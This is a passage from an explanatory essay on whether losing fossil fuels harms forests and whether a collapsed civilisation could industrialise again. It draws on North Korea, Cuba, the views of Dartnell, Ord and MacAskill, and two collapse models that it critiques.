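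The World-Earth model leaves out the need for farmland, but losing fossil fuel can damage forests through the food supply even if people burn no extra wood. With little fertiliser, North Korean rice fields yielded 3.1 tonnes per hectare, compared with about 6 under normal conditions, so the same amount of rice needed almost twice as much land. Farmers cleared steep slopes, which soon lost soil and fertility, and the bare hillsides made floods worse.

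The damage was partly reversible. 38 North's *North Korean Forestlands Have Rebounded in Recent Years* (2020) found from satellite data that forest had been spreading since 2015 under a state planting campaign, though villagers in remote areas were still cutting trees. NK News' *North Korea on pace to restore 6.5K square miles of forest* (2025) described a South Korean study that put the gain since 2014 at 1.33 million hectares, almost twice the official loss during the famine. The study warned that fuel shortages could undo this gain. But Elves-Powell and colleagues found that forest loss had accelerated to more than 200 km² a year between 2019 and 2021. The studies may differ in how they count young plantations, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

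Cuba appears to be a contrary case. Its forest area grew from 20,580 km² in 1990 to 32,420 km² in 2020, according to UN data in IndexMundi's *Cuba*. But the figures for the early 1990s rise by exactly 377 km² every year, which suggests they were interpolated between two surveys, so they can't show whether Cubans cut more wood in the worst years. The later growth is better established, because the government began a large planting programme in 1998, according to Green Left's *Almost a third of Cuba is forest thanks to program* (2016). Forest growth has slowed recently, and seedling production has fallen by almost 40% since 2020, according to CiberCuba's *Fires, logging, and reduced reforestation* (2025).

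Evidence from the two countries only partly supports the models' link between lost fuel and lost forest. The link was strongest where people needed heat in winter and had to grow nearly all their own food. A government could later reverse some of the damage without restoring the fuel supply.

### How far the comparison goes

These shocks were much faster than depletion is likely to be, so people had less time to adapt. North Korea's oil imports fell by about 14% a year for six years, whereas oil use would need to fall by only 2–3% a year to leave some of today's reserves unused.

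In another way, the two countries were better off than they would have been if every country had lost its fuel at once. They could receive food aid, buy some oil from other suppliers, and import machinery that foreign factories had made with fossil fuel.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 affected many countries at once, but it cut off only part of the world's fuel, and governments could respond by electrifying faster. Cuba and North Korea hardly had that option in 1990. It is too early to judge the lasting effects of the 2026 shortage.

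### Could a fallen civilisation industrialise again?

A civilisation might also fall for some other reason, such as a war or a pandemic, and never recover because earlier generations had burned the fuel that was easiest to extract. The first coal miners and oil drillers used simple tools on shallow deposits. Many of those deposits are now empty, and survivors might lack the machines to reach the rest.

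The scientist Lewis Dartnell is the most cautious of three well-known writers on the subject. His book *The Knowledge* (2014) set out what survivors would need to know to rebuild industry, from farming to electricity. In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Windmills and water wheels can provide motion and electricity, but it is harder to produce the intense heat needed to make iron, glass, bricks and cement. Charcoal can supply that heat, but the trees compete with crops for land. Dartnell therefore thought a new industrial society would have the best chance in a region with large forests and fast-flowing rivers.

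The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that even a very severe collapse would probably not be permanent. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, so they did not depend on one lucky accident. Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including improved crops, metal in the ruins and books. Ord thinks these would help make up for the missing fuel.

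In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery, but he regards the loss of easily reached fossil fuel as one of the main reasons for doubt. He thinks enough coal remains near the surface for a second industrial revolution, but that people could use it up if they keep burning it. He therefore sees leaving coal in the ground as a kind of insurance, as well as a benefit to the climate.

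All three agree that coal would help. They differ mainly over how much a new society would need it and how much that society would inherit.

### Coal, scrap, charcoal and rivers

The early industrial revolution used little coal by modern standards. Britain mined very roughly two billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, about 0.2% of present world reserves. Surface mines produce around 40% of the world's coal today, so survivors would not have to dig deep everywhere. But these mines are unevenly spread, and many abandoned pits would flood. MacAskill's warning is right in principle, but coal is the fossil fuel people are most likely to stop using before it runs out.

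Metal would be easier to find than it was for the first industrial societies. Buildings, vehicles and machines contain more than 20 billion tonnes of steel, and a much smaller population could use this stock for a very long time. Thin sheets would rust away within decades, but thick beams and rails would last much longer. Smiths could reshape small pieces over a charcoal fire. Melting steel on a large scale would still take a lot of heat, though less than making new iron from ore.

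Charcoal can support a modern iron industry. Brazil's charcoal furnaces make millions of tonnes of iron a year, largely with wood from eucalyptus plantations. A tonne of iron takes about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, which takes about 2.5 tonnes of dry wood to make. A hectare of good plantation grows around 20 tonnes of wood a year, enough for about eight tonnes of iron. Matching Britain's 1850 output of about 2.3 million tonnes of iron would take less than 3,000 km² of such plantations.

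Replacing all of Britain's coal would have been much harder. The roughly 60 million tonnes mined in 1850 held as much energy as about 100 million tonnes of dry wood. British woodland grows perhaps three tonnes per hectare a year, so supplying that much wood would have taken some 330,000 km² of woodland, more than the area of Great Britain. Eucalyptus plantations in Brazil could grow the same amount on about 50,000 km². These figures support Dartnell's view that location would matter, and that heat would be a tighter limit than iron. A society that tried to run all its industry on charcoal would also risk the outcome in the World-Earth model, where using biomass for production destroys the forest.

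Hydropower could relieve much of that pressure. Water wheels drove many early textile mills, and rivers provide nearly all of Norway's electricity. In 1905 Norwegian engineers began using hydroelectric power to make nitrogen fertiliser from air, so the input that North Korean farms lacked most can be made without fossil fuel. Electricity can also melt scrap steel. But someone must first make generators, copper wire and bearings, and old dams and turbines will not last for centuries without repair.

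On this evidence, a second industrial revolution looks possible, but it would probably be slower than the first and initially limited to a few favourable regions. Nobody has built an industrial economy entirely without fossil fuel. Brazil's charcoal furnaces and Norway's early fertiliser works relied on machines made by coal-powered industry.

### When a small population forgets

Whether survivors keep the necessary skills may matter as much as fuel. Dolgonosov (2020), in *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change*, models how knowledge depends on the number of people. With N for the population and Q for the knowledge in active use:

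change in Q = w × N − Q / (h × N)

In the model, each person adds knowledge at a constant rate w. Knowledge stays in use for a time h × N, where N is the population, because more people can remember and teach more of it. Additions balance losses when the amount of active knowledge is Q = w × h × N², so halving the population eventually cuts active knowledge to a quarter. Books may survive longer, but the model excludes knowledge that nobody uses.

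Fossil fuel's share of total energy falls as knowledge grows, because people learn to use other sources. If warming reduces the population enough, this process reverses. In one run, the share falls to 35% in 2182 and then rises again, and the population drops below 100 million by 2348. Dolgonosov explains that the survivors forget how to produce cleaner energy and have to return to fuels that need no complex technology.

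The direction is plausible, but the model treats simple fuel as fossil fuel. It sets the fossil share at 95–98% when there is no knowledge at all, whereas people before the industrial age mostly burned wood. Its fossil fuel also can't run out. If the easily extracted coal and oil were gone, survivors would have to turn to biomass, as rural North Koreans did.

The model also can't show whether a small population could recover. In its equations, population growth depends on the square of the population, while losses are proportional to the population. With the constants that best fit past data, any population below about 300 million shrinks to nothing, even without warming. The real population was below that level for nearly all of human history, and it still grew. Small groups of survivors therefore die out in the model because of the form of its equations, which isn't evidence that real survivors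 would.

### Repeated collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, modelled civilisations that collapse and recover several times. Each civilisation has two stocks, technology and resources. Every year, technology grows a little and people use up a fixed amount of resources. The civilisation collapses when resources run out, or at random with a small yearly probability. It then stays inactive for a set number of years and restarts with a fixed share of its original resources.

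Blanco and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of ten imagined futures, running each 200 times. Two use up no resources and never collapse. Another collapses in about a third of its runs, and the remaining seven always collapse. The share of time that a civilisation is active ranges from 38% to 100%.

A future called "Living with the Land" has the lowest figure. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. It then alternates between a century of inactivity and 24 years of activity, because each restart begins with only 60 units. Over 1,000 years, it is active for about 384.

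Blanco and colleagues conclude that the rate of resource use and the share of resources recovered after a collapse have the greatest influence in most of these futures, but their equations suggest that how long recovery takes can matter just as much. In "Living with the Land", raising the recovered share from 10% to 80% increases the active time to about 70%, while shortening the recovery from 100 years to five increases it to about 87%.

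They also found that small changes near certain thresholds can make a large difference. Some of this effect comes from the simulation's 1,000-year limit. If "Living with the Land" used 0.5 units a year, its resources would last 1,200 years, so it would be classed as permanently active even though it was still heading for collapse.

Blanco and colleagues chose the parameter values to match the story behind each future, rather than estimating them from real societies. They assumed, for example, that centralised governments recover faster but are more vulnerable to repeated collapse. But North Korea shows that a centralised state can also recover very slowly.

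The model assumes that societies always recover from collapse, which is the more serious problem when applying it to one that has burned its easy fuel. Each collapse restores the same amount of resources, no matter how many came before. That fits a forest that regrows or scrap that can be reused, but not coal. Technology also has no effect on resource use or recovery, so losing most of it changes almost nothing in the results. The model can therefore be used to compare how often different civilisations would be active if they always recovered, but not to test whether they would.

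Blanco and colleagues are more convincing in their practical suggestions. They point to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds more than a million seed samples, and to collections of essential knowledge like the one Dartnell proposed, though they warn that later people might not understand the knowledge. Written instructions can describe how to run a furnace, but much of the skill comes from practice, and survivors might need years to relearn it.
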